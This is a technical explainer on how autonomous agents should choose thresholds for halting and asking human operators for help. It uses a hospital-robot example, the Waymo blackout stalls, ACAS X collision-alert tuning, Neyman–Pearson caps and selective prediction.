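| 100 | 1% | 2.16 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.172 |
| 180 | 5% | 2.98 | 0.14% | 84% | 0.198 |
| 199 or more | Never | None | 0% | 100% | 0.200 |

An alarm can become useless well before *m* reaches 199. With the robot's two bell curves, the likelihood ratio can rise without limit, so a high enough score justifies halting whenever *m* is below that value. A real detector may never produce such strong evidence. If no score were more than 20 times as probable in a novel state as in a familiar one, halting would stop being worthwhile once *m* passed about 149.

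Danger in familiar states affects the threshold much more than danger in novel states does. One extra unit of danger in every familiar state would roughly double the loss from a needless halt, and so roughly double the probability at which the robot should halt. One extra unit in novel states would only reduce the 200 in the formula to 199.

Both kinds of danger depend on where the agent is, and may change during a task. A robot in a lift doorway would do better to roll clear of the doors and then stop. Designers can often reduce *m* by changing what the robot does when it halts, while leaving the detector as it is.

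### When there aren't enough operators

A price of 1 unit per request assumes that an operator is free to answer. Suppose the hospital group has 100 robots, which together make 6,000 checks an hour, and four operators, who can each answer 30 requests an hour. At a threshold of 1.81, the robots would make about 216 requests an hour, but the operators can answer only 120.

If we ignore the roughly three warranted requests an hour, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 2%. That requires a threshold of about 2.05, which raises the miss rate from 42% to 52%. The hospital would choose the same threshold if it had unlimited operators but each halt cost about 1.6 units instead of 1.

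Economists call the additional 0.6 a *shadow price*. It is what the hospital would gain by answering one more request an hour, because the least useful request at this threshold prevents 1.6 units of damage on average and uses operator time worth 1 unit. The shadow price also helps the hospital decide whether to hire. A fifth operator would cost 30 units an hour, and the lower threshold would prevent about 45 units of damage an hour.

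A hospital that receives 120 requests an hour and can answer 120 will have a queue, because requests don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, some robots have to wait, and the operators have no spare time to catch up. The standard queueing formula gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and the checks vary in length around an average of two minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait for an operator |
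|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75% | 1 minute |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

To keep the average wait to a minute, the hospital would need to limit requests to 90 an hour. The false-alarm rate would then be 1.5%, the rate it would choose if a halt cost about 2 units. Letting the robots slow down before halting would also help. With the two thresholds worked out earlier, 100 robots would make about 109 requests an hour. Four operators could answer them, but the average wait would be over four minutes.

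The formula also assumes that the robots' requests are independent. They aren't during a power cut, when every robot meets the same novel state at the same time. If all 100 called at once, four operators who normally answer promptly would need 50 minutes to get through the calls. A base rate of one in 1,000 can describe a steady rate of unrelated surprises, or long periods of calm with an occasional hour in which almost everything is new, and these two patterns need very different numbers of staff.

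### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later, a car would occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

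The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and city officials complained that the company once took almost an hour to respond.

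These accounts don't show how many of the 1,500 cars stalled because they were waiting for an answer. Waymo blames the backlog for delays only "in some cases", and attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. But the harm from the stalled cars clearly fell mostly on people outside the company, including whoever was waiting for that ambulance.

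Each halt also did more harm as the number of halts grew. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block one another and the vehicles sent to move them. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams, and suggests that staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than a staff shortage would explain. He also says that staff may have answered, but the cars rejected their suggestions as unsafe.

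Smith mainly objects to the fallback itself. Under the car industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over. He says a car that waits for help by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. In the terms used above, Waymo's fallback had a high *m*, which would have been lower if the car could have pulled over before asking for help.

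Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information in effect improves the detector, because a dark traffic light is less surprising during a known power cut. Crossing with fewer confirmations also raises the threshold, so more mistakes may get through. Whether the higher threshold is right depends on how often remote workers had stopped a car from doing something dangerous, and Waymo gives no figure for this in its post.

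Waymo also refused to tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote operator, or when it would be able to respond faster. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can repeat the hospital's staffing calculation for San Francisco.

### Pricing collision warnings

TCAS relies on rules that engineers adjusted by hand over several decades. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed its successor, ACAS X, by setting explicit costs for alerts and collisions and having a computer find the policy with the lowest expected cost. An alert counts as a fallback here because it makes the pilots abandon their planned course. It also carries some danger, since a climb or descent can cause a collision between two aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

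Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, gave a collision a cost of 1 and an alert a cost of λ. They counted a near miss as a collision if two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They set λ to 0.1, which they call arbitrary. If an alert were certain to prevent a collision, alerting would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeded 10%. They also proved that no policy with the same alert rate as the optimal one has fewer collisions, a result similar to Chow's in 1957 for rejected characters.

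They then tested a simple version of the new logic on 500,000 simulated encounters, based on nine months of radar data from across the United States. It alerted in 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS, but it was less safe. Its *risk ratio*, the probability of a near miss with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.136, compared with 0.0554 for TCAS. This difference was due partly to the penalty for alerting and partly to TCAS being able to change its instructions as an encounter developed, while the new logic had to keep to its first one.

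Without either system, about one encounter in 321 ended in a near miss, at an average cost of 0.0031 per encounter. At a price of 0.1, the new logic's alerts alone cost 0.0131, so having no warning system would have cost less. The new logic alerted too often for its own stated price because, in its model, the two aircraft were on course to meet and could avoid each other only by climbing or descending. In the test, most of them would have passed safely to one side. The model's base rate was therefore too high, as it would be if a hospital designer assumed that one state in 100 is novel when the true rate is one in 1,000.

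By the same figures, the new logic is better than no system if an alert is less than about a fiftieth as bad as a near miss. TCAS prevented a few more near misses than the new logic but issued many more alerts, so it is better than the new logic only if an alert is less than about one 1,500th as bad as a near miss. That ratio may be reasonable when an accident could kill hundreds of people.

Kochenderfer and colleagues also used the test to measure the danger of the fallback, by separating the near misses that the systems caused from those they failed to prevent. Alerts caused nearly half of the near misses that remained with TCAS and about a third of those that remained with the new logic.

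The new logic also gave no alert when two aircraft at similar heights were less than five seconds apart, because the model assumed that a pilot takes five seconds to respond. The aircraft were likely to come too close with or without an alert, so alerting would only have added its own penalty. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that if some pilots might respond at once, the logic should alert in those last few seconds as well.

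By 2011, the Lincoln engineers had lowered the penalty for an alert to 0.01 and added separate penalties of 0.01 for reversing an instruction and 0.009 for strengthening one. Each second without an alert received a reward of 0.0001. The engineers still described these values as somewhat arbitrary.

Holland and colleagues describe how the engineers adjusted the penalties in nine rounds over fifteen months. The first version issued fewer alerts than TCAS but reversed its instructions almost five times as often. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the change in climb or descent the alert required.

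That last penalty led the system to try a fallback first, replacing instructions to climb or descend with milder ones, such as levelling off, which the pilots often intended to do anyway. The system could strengthen the instruction later if the danger grew. It did so 6% more often than TCAS, but it issued 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that required a climb or descent.

| Version of the new system | Its risk ratio | TCAS risk ratio | Alerts compared with TCAS |
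|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 prototype | 0.136 | 0.0554 | 74% fewer |
| 2012 version | 0.0480 | 0.0896 | 40% fewer |
| 2013 version | 0.0148 | 0.0360 | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Later prototype | 0.0028 | 0.008 | 18% fewer |

All the results in the table come from simulations. The 2012 figures are from Kochenderfer and colleagues. The last row is from *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, who simulated 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft carried a warning system. Holland and colleagues give the reduction in alerts as 59% in their summary and 50% in their discussion of the results. The ratios for TCAS vary more than tenfold because the tests differed, so only the comparisons within each row are reliable.

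From 2012 onwards, the new system had both a lower risk ratio and fewer alerts than TCAS. Changing the penalty for alerts can't achieve both by itself, because with a fixed model and a fixed set of instructions, a higher penalty gives fewer alerts but more collisions. The new system improved on both because it was optimised, whereas TCAS was hand-tuned, and because the engineers could use gentler instructions. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, despite issuing fewer alerts on average, the 2012 version issued 38% more than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, a normal manoeuvre that the engineers had not included in their model.

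Lee and colleagues note that no system can eliminate the risk of a near miss, partly because pilots and controllers will accept only so many alerts. The engineers adjusted the penalties without ever measuring what an alert costs an airline or its passengers. They stopped when the safety figures and alert rates were acceptable, and required every figure to be at least as good as TCAS's. Kochenderfer and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 2010, because people may find it hard to say how many alerts are as bad as one collision. They suggested that it may be easier to decide how safe the system must be and then choose the λ that achieves it.

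## Fixing an error rate instead of costs: the Neyman–Pearson criterion

A designer using the *Neyman–Pearson criterion* caps one error rate, usually the false-alarm rate, and then minimizes the other. This is useful when people can't agree on what a collision costs, because they may still agree on an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed the criterion for testing scientific hypotheses. They doubted that any calculation of probabilities could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, such as a rule that rejects a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred tests. For an AI agent, the hypothesis is that the present state is familiar, and halting means rejecting it. An agent that halts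 needlessly rejects a true hypothesis, and one that misses an unfamiliar state accepts a false one.

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to whoever uses the test. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Mathematics can't settle this, because the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are.

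### The lemma

A designer can meet any cap on false alarms by making the agent halt less often, but some ways of doing this detect far more novel states than others. Suppose the hospital robot may halt in at most 0.1% of familiar states. If it halts whenever its score is above 3.09, it detects about 14% of novel states. If it halts only when its score is between 2 and about 2.02, it has the same false-alarm rate but detects less than 1% of novel states.

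The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best rule for any cap, α. Among all rules with a false-alarm rate of at most α, the one that misses least halts when

*L* > *k*

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, and *k* is the cut-off that makes the false-alarm rate equal to α. If the score can take only a few values, there may be no cut-off that gives exactly α, and the agent would have to decide borderline cases at random to reach it.

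We can prove the lemma by comparing this rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. The rules differ only in group A, the states where only the likelihood-ratio rule halts, and group B, the states where only the other rule halts. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, a familiar state has the same probability, *a*, of falling in A as in B. Every state in A has a likelihood ratio above *k*, so a novel state falls in A with a probability of at least *ka*. Every state in B has a ratio of *k* or less, so a novel state falls in B with a probability of at most *ka*. The likelihood-ratio rule is therefore at least as likely as the other rule to detect a novel state. If the other rule has a lower false-alarm rate, a familiar state is less likely to fall in B than in A, and the conclusion still holds.

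*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post on statistics, explains the lemma in economic terms. The cap works like a budget. Halting in a given state uses up budget in proportion to the state's probability in familiar conditions, and adds detection in proportion to its probability in novel ones. The best plan is to halt in the states with the highest likelihood ratios first, because they give the most detection per unit of budget, and to keep adding states in that order until the budget runs out. The ratio at that point is the rate at which a slightly larger budget would increase detection. At a score of 3.09 the robot's ratio is about 65, so raising the cap by 0.01 percentage points would raise the detection rate by about 0.65 points.

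The lemma can also settle a choice between two plausible detectors. Suppose the robot takes five readings of a wall at a known distance to check whether its sensor has become noisier. It could measure the spread of the readings around the known distance or around their own average. Neyman and Pearson worked through the equivalent statistical problem, with each test set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the noise has doubled, the test using the known distance misses the change 42% of the time, and the test using the average misses it 49% of the time. The first is the likelihood-ratio test, so no other test of the five readings with the same false-alarm rate would miss the change less often.

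Heng and Soh point out in *Know When to Abstain* (2025) that the lemma applies equally to any score that rises with the likelihood ratio. The robot's score does, so the lemma applies to it.

### One ratio and two ways to choose the cut-off

Chow's rule for alarms also compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, which is about 5.0 for the robot. The two criteria therefore give the same kind of rule and differ only in how the designer chooses the cut-off. Every threshold that minimises cost is also the best one for some cap. For example, the robot's cost-based threshold of 1.81 is the best one for a cap of 3.5%.

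| | Cost-based rule | Cap on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Designer supplies | Costs and base rate | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Designer finds out | Both error rates | Miss rate and implied price of a miss |
| If novel states become more common | Threshold should fall | Threshold stays the same |

Programmers use this connection to find rules that satisfy a cap. Davenport (2007), in *Error Control for Support Vector Machines*, trains classifiers with a cost-minimising algorithm to keep the false-alarm rate below a set level. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to problems with more than two classes. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best rule also has the same form under both kinds of specification when a system must classify familiar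 cases and reject novel ones.

The ROC curve also shows this connection, because its slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there. The National Academies' *Appendix D* uses the slope to choose the threshold for a medical screening test. It counts a false positive as a harm of 0.05 years and a correct detection as a benefit of 0.5 years. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best point on the curve has a slope of (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.90, and the test detects 80% of cases. If only 1% had it, the best slope would be 9.9, and a positive result would require much stronger evidence. A doctor who fixed the false-positive rate would use the same point on the curve for both groups.

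### The robot under a cap, and the price it implies

Capping the false-alarm rate at 0.1% puts the robot's threshold at 3.09. The robot then halts needlessly only once or twice a day, but misses 86% of novel states. Its total cost is 0.174 per decision, compared with 0.121 for the cost-based rule and 0.2 for never halting. The cap therefore achieves only about a third of the cost reduction that the cost-based rule does.

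The hospital may not have meant to accept such a poor trade-off. It can work backwards from the alarm rule to find the cost of a miss that would justify the cap. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is 65.4 and the odds against novelty are 999 to 1, so a warranted halt would have to save about 15 times (999/65.4) the cost of a needless one. Both kinds of halt cost 1 unit, so the cap implies that a miss costs about 16 units, whereas the hospital's own estimate is 200.

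| Cap on false alarms | Threshold | Miss rate | Implied cost of a miss | Actual cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 24% | 570 | 0.148 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 36% | 276 | 0.123 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 63% | 71 | 0.136 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 86% | 16 | 0.174 |

A cap of 5% does almost as well as the cost-based rule here, but only by luck. How bad a cap implies a miss to be depends on the base rate of novel states as well as the detector. A cap of 0.1% would imply that a miss is as bad as only 2.5 needless halts if one state in 100 were novel, and as bad as 154 if one in 10,000 were. It would match the hospital's 200 units if about one state in 13,000 were novel.

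Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, warn that designers can't translate a cap precisely into costs when they don't know the distributions. The cost of 16 implied by the robot's cap assumes that novel states have an average score of 2. If the average were 1, the same cap would imply a cost of about 76. Both figures are well below 200, so the calculation can still reveal a large mismatch.

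### Choosing which error to cap

Many fields customarily cap the rate of the worse error. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the example of cancer diagnosis, where a false positive causes extra expense and anxiety but a missed cancer can be fatal. They would cap the share of cancers missed and then minimise false positives.

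By that reasoning the hospital should cap the robot's misses. A cap of 10% gives a threshold of 0.72, a false-alarm rate of 24% and about 340 needless halts a day. But the hospital can't check the 10%, which comes from the assumed bell curve for novel states. If their average score is really 1, the robot will miss 39% of them. The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time, since missed states don't raise an alarm.

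A cap on false alarms depends only on familiar states, which the robot encounters all day. If novel states have an average score of 1, a threshold of 3.09 still gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The miss rate rises from 86% to 98%, but the hospital made no promise about misses. Neyman and Pearson remark that errors of the first kind, the false alarms, are very easy to control. In a 1928 paper, quoted in *Significance, Power, and the Will to Believe* (2009), they had already described the second source of error, misses, as the harder one.

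A cap on misses therefore needs either a trustworthy model of novel states or a representative sample of them. Tong and colleagues had a sample when they applied their method to forecasts of mass killings by governments. Of their 6,365 cases, 60 preceded a mass killing. They suggest a cap of 20% on missed killings if political scientists want a false-alarm rate of at most 40%. At those rates, a forecaster would catch 48 of the 60 and raise about 2,500 false alarms, or roughly 50 for each killing caught. The 60 cases were enough for a statistical guarantee of that cap, but a hospital with no examples of novel states can't guarantee any cap.

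Capping false alarms also helps when the designer doesn't know how much higher novel states will score than familiar ones. Neyman and Pearson show that if novelty can only shift the bell curve of scores upwards, without changing its width, the same threshold is best for every size of shift. The robot can use 3.09 whether novel states have an average score of 1, 2 or 5. But the cost-based threshold depends on that average, because the designer has to know how many more novel states the robot would detect for each extra false alarm.

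This advantage disappears if novelty can also produce unusually low scores, as a dead camera might, because no single rule is then best against both kinds of novelty. The designer could split the allowance and halt both below −3.29 and above 3.29, but the robot would then miss 90% of the original kind of novel state instead of 86%. Neyman and Pearson acknowledge that in such cases the designer may have to consider how probable the alternatives are, which is some of the information a cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

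### The case for caps

Supporters of caps often start by arguing that harm is hard to quantify. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) points out that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to assign a precise cost. Franc and colleagues object on more technical grounds that the costs a designer has to compare are often in different physical units. For the robot, these might be minutes of delay, spilled medicines and injuries.

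Base rates can be just as hard to find. Scott and Nowak describe engineers who have to break machines deliberately to collect examples of faults, so the share of faults in their data doesn't show how often machines fail in use. Similarly, cancer is far more common among patients at a cancer research centre than in the general population. A designer who takes the base rate from such data will set the wrong cost-based threshold.

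The base rate can also change after the agent is in use. *Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* (2010) argues that a cost-minimising rule can then become arbitrarily bad, whereas a Neyman–Pearson rule is immune. But the Neyman–Pearson rule is immune only in the sense that it remains the best by its own criterion, which leaves out the base rate. Its error rates don't depend on the base rate, but neither do the robot's at a threshold of 1.81. In both cases, a change in the base rate changes what those error rates cost.

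Supporters also object to judging an alarm by a single average. *Neyman-Pearson Classification* describes a cancer detector that misses half of all malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If one tumour in 1,000 is malignant, its overall error rate is only about 1%, and a detector that never flagged anything would have an even lower rate, 0.1%. But the example is an argument against giving both errors the same weight, which a cost-based rule doesn't do. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of the field, treats minimising overall error, minimising cost and capping an error rate as three separate aims.

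The best argument for a cap on false alarms may be that outsiders can check it. At one check a minute, a cap of 0.1% allows about 43 needless halts in a 30-day month. If the operators log 200, the hospital can tell the supplier that the robot isn't meeting its specification, and neither side has to put a price on an injury. To check whether a threshold minimises cost, they would have to agree on that price and estimate how many novel states the robot missed.

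A cap can also come directly from a physical limit. Scott and Nowak suggest setting the false-alarm rate of a network intrusion detector so that it flags as many events as the staff can inspect. The hospital group with four operators for 100 robots faced the same kind of limit.

### The case for costs

Supporters of the cost-based rule reply that the missing information matters whether or not the designer uses it. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) used signal detection theory to study how much the harm from a mistake should affect scientists' standards of evidence. They conclude that deciding where to set such a threshold requires information about base rates.

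Setting a false-alarm cap without considering the base rate can greatly increase the cost of errors. If one state in 100 is novel, a robot with a cap of 0.1% has an average cost of 1.73 per decision, compared with 0.44 at the best threshold and 1 if it always halted. The robot's false-alarm record would not reveal the problem, because its false-alarm rate would still be within the cap.

A cap can also require decisions that look absurd individually. At a score of 3, just below the capped threshold, the state has a 5% chance of being novel. Acting therefore has an expected cost of about 10 units and halting has a cost of 1, but the robot acts. The cap also raises the robot's costs in the long run, so Neyman and Pearson could not defend it here by saying that they offered a long-run policy and made no claim about particular cases.

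*Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) discusses the corresponding dispute in statistics. Jerzy Neyman recommended fixed error rates, while Harold Jeffreys preferred to calculate the probability of each hypothesis. Berger finds it troubling that such approaches can lead to very different practical conclusions from the same data.

A more formal objection to using one cap everywhere is that testing every hypothesis at the same level, such as 0.05, conflicts with maximising expected utility. Someone who breaks with expected utility in this way will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose, known as a Dutch book. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane start from the known conflict and measure how fast such a person loses, to separate slight inconsistency from gross inconsistency.

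Suppose a hospital has two fleets of robots that are the same size and meet novel states equally often, but novel states have an average score of 1 for the old robots and 3 for the new ones. If needless halts are capped at 0.1% for each fleet, the old robots detect 2% of novel states and the new ones 46%, an average of 24%. If the hospital gives almost the whole allowance to the new robots, the average rises to 27% with the same total number of needless halts. The separate caps reduce detections because each needless halt allowed to the new robots lets them detect far more novel states than one allowed to the old robots. Setting a single cost for misses across both fleets would have produced the better division automatically.

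Such arguments have changed few minds. Malinsky, in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, reports that many scientists see little relevance in theorems about gambling, because scientists don't bet. This objection is weaker for a hospital, which trades the operators' time against damage thousands of times a day, even though it doesn't gamble in the ordinary sense. In the example, it gets fewer detections than it could for the same amount of operator time.

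Neyman and Pearson also assumed that all errors of the first kind are equally bad, so that only their frequency matters. But a robot that halts needlessly in the doorway of a lift has made a worse error than one that halts in an empty corridor. A single cap on the rate of needless halts treats both the same, whereas a designer who works with costs can assign them different costs.

Scott and Nowak recommend the method whose number the designer can set more realistically. This advice is sensible when the staff can handle only so many calls, or when a regulator needs a figure to enforce. It is weaker when the designer picks 5% or 0.1% because it is a familiar round number. That replaces a rough estimate of the costs with a precise figure unrelated to them.

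### Minimax rules

A *minimax* rule makes the worst case as good as possible. It suits a designer who has no base rate and doesn't want to pick a cap. In the version Davenport studies, the designer minimises the larger of the two error rates, which requires neither a base rate nor costs. With the robot's two bell curves, this gives a threshold of 1, where both rates are 15.9%. But at the robot's actual base rate, using this threshold amounts to treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt.

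The result is worse if the designer includes the costs and allows any base rate, because the worst case is then a world in which every state is novel. Keeping the cost down to 1 in that world requires halting every time, so the minimax robot never moves.

The rule becomes more useful if the designer can limit the base rate to a range. If the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100, the worst case is one in 100, because the robot's cost always rises with the base rate. The minimax threshold is then the best threshold for that rate, 0.65. But if novel states turn out to be rare, a robot using this threshold will make hundreds of pointless calls a day.

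A gentler version minimises *regret*, the extra cost of a threshold compared with the best one for the true base rate. It gives a threshold of about 1.2.

| Rule | Threshold | Highest cost in the range | Highest regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax cost | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Minimax regret | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Best if one in 1,000 is novel | 1.81 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| False alarms capped at 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.73 | 1.29 |

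The regret rule seems the most reasonable of these for a hospital that has no idea where in the range the true value lies. If the hospital thinks one in 1,000 is much more likely than the extremes, it should set a higher threshold.

### Ranges of costs and checked caps

People who can't agree on a cost may be able to agree on a range. Suppose the hospital's managers value a miss at 50 units and its nurses at 1,000. If one state in 1,000 is novel, the best threshold is 2.5 for the managers, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, and 1.0 for the nurses, which gives 16%. Neither group has reason to accept a rate outside that range, so both should reject the cap of 0.1%. They still have to choose a rate within the range.

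This method stops being useful when too much is uncertain at once. If the base rate could also be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the interval runs from −0.16 to 3.66, which rules out almost nothing. The hospital would then do better to collect evidence about how often novel states occur than to keep arguing about costs.

A hospital that prefers a cap can still check how many needless halts the cap treats as equal to one miss. It first chooses a provisional cap, perhaps from the number of calls its operators can answer, and finds the threshold from familiar states. It then works out the number of halts for several plausible base rates and asks the people affected whether they accept it. For the cap of 0.1%, a nurse would have to agree that a miss is no worse than 2.5, 16 or 154 needless halts, depending on whether one state in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 is novel. If she rejects the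 first two figures and nobody can show that novel states are as rare as the third requires, the cap is too strict. The hospital could raise it or, if the operators have no time for more calls, use the gap between 16 and 200 to argue for hiring another operator.

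## Selective prediction: rejecting doubtful and unfamiliar inputs

So far, the hospital robot has only had to judge whether its state is novel. Many systems also have to give an answer, such as which ward a parcel is for, and they can get it wrong even in a familiar case. In *selective prediction*, a system answers some cases and rejects the rest. A good rule rejects a case if it is too unlike the training data, or if it is of a known kind but the answer is too doubtful.

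### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0, the selective risk is the error rate among the answers. A low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also known, because a robot that reads one neatly printed label a day and rejects the rest will hardly ever make a mistake.

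Suppose the robot has to read 100 handwritten labels a day, which fall into five groups of 20 by legibility. It starts with the clearest group and works down.

| Labels | Chance of misreading each | Coverage so far | Expected misreadings so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest 20 | 1% | 20% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Next 20 | 3% | 40% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Next 20 | 5% | 60% | 1.8 | 3% |
| Next 20 | 15% | 80% | 4.8 | 6% |
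| Worst 20 | 36% | 100% | 12 | 12% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots the last column against the third. In this example it rises slowly and then steeply, because the last labels are much harder to read than the first. Its right-hand end, 12%, is the error rate of a robot that never rejects a label. If the robot rejected labels at random, the curve would be flat at 12%, since the labels it read would be no clearer than the rest.

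Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) interprets this area as the expected selective risk when the required coverage is picked at random. The five risks in the table average 4.8%. Like the area under the ROC curve, this average includes settings that nobody would use, such as having the robot read only a fifth of its labels.

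### Three ways to choose the cut-off

A designer can choose a point on the curve by setting a price for rejections, a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk.

| Designer sets | System then | Result for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Price: a rejection costs an eighth of a misreading | Minimises total cost | 60% coverage, 3% risk |
| Required coverage: at least 80% | Minimises selective risk | 80% coverage, 6% risk |
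| Permitted risk: at most 3% | Maximises coverage | 60% coverage, 3% risk |

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* compares three ways to formulate the choice between answering and rejecting a case. The first leads to Chow's rule, and the other two suit a designer who can't assign a loss to a rejection. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system works out the expected loss of its best answer and rejects the case if that loss is above a cut-off. The result holds for any loss, so some errors can count as worse than others.

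As with Chow's rejected characters, reading a doubtful label instead of a clearer one can only add mistakes. The best rule is therefore to read the labels in order, starting with the clearest, and the designer's specification determines only where to stop.

The permitted risk and the cut-off are easy to confuse. If the hospital permits a selective risk of 6%, the robot should still read labels that it has a 15% chance of misreading, because the clearer labels bring the average down. A programmer who used 6% as the cut-off would make the robot stop at 60% coverage and needlessly reject 20 labels a day.

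Each specification also implies a judgment about how bad a rejection is compared with a misreading. A manager who insists on 80% coverage makes the robot read some labels that it has a 15% chance of misreading, so she is treating a rejection as at least 0.15 times as bad as a misreading. If she thinks a rejection is less bad than that, she should accept lower coverage.

The specifications also lead to different results when conditions change. Suppose the handwriting gets worse and the chance of misreading each label doubles. With a required coverage of 80%, the robot still reads 80 labels, but its selective risk rises to 12%. With a permitted risk of 3%, its coverage falls from 60% to about 27%, and the staff have to read the rest. With a price of an eighth, it still reads 60 labels, now with a risk of 6%, because the third group is still worth reading at that price.

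The 27% figure depends on random selection. Reading only the clearest group would give a risk of 2%, and reading the second group as well would give 4%. To reach exactly 3%, the robot has to read about a third of the second group, chosen at random. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* includes this randomisation in its general rule. Randomisation is rarely needed in practice, because a score with many possible values seldom gives many inputs the same value.

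The general rule doesn't need exact probabilities, either. It only needs a score that ranks the labels correctly, because the designer can find the cut-off by testing the robot on labels with known answers. For example, a robot that overstates its confidence in every label by the same amount still ranks them correctly. But if it compares its stated confidence directly with a price, it will read too many labels.

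### Why a confident answer can be wrong about novelty

All of this assumes that each case belongs to a kind the system knows. A classifier assigns a probability to each known answer, and these probabilities add up to 100% even if none of the answers is right.

A robot that can recognise only medicine boxes and linen bags might meet an object that has a 98% chance of being something new, a 1.9% chance of being a medicine box and a 0.1% chance of being a linen bag. Its classifier leaves out the 98% and divides all its confidence between the two known kinds in the ratio 19 to 1, so it gives the object a 95% chance of being a medicine box. Chow's rule, set to reject answers with more than a one-in-eight chance of error, accepts that answer.

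Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem in general. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which all the known kinds are equally probable for every object. With two known kinds, the classifier always gives each of them 50%, whether the chance that the object is something new is 1% or 99%. The robot therefore accepts every object if the cut-off is below 50%, even those that are almost certainly new, and rejects every object if it is above 50%, even those that are almost certainly familiar.

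They also show that, when the only aim is to reject an unseen kind, the best rule can look like Chow's rule in reverse. It rejects an object when the classifier's confidence is *high* compared with the true probability of its answer. In the first example, the classifier's 95% is 50 times the true 1.9%. This ratio is always 1 divided by the chance that the object is of a known kind, here 1/0.02, so a high ratio means that the object is probably new. But the classifier can't calculate the ratio, because it doesn't have the true probability.

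A classifier may well be less confident when it sees unfamiliar objects, and many novelty detectors rely on this. The counterexample shows only that this drop in confidence isn't guaranteed.

### One rule for doubt and novelty

Franc and colleagues give the best rule for a system that meets both doubtful and novel inputs. Their Theorem 1 (2023) uses the same quantities as the alarm version of Chow's rule, plus the expected loss from an ordinary mistake. In the notation used for the robot, the system should reject an input when

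*r* + (*A*₁ − *H*₁) × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × *L* > *H*₀

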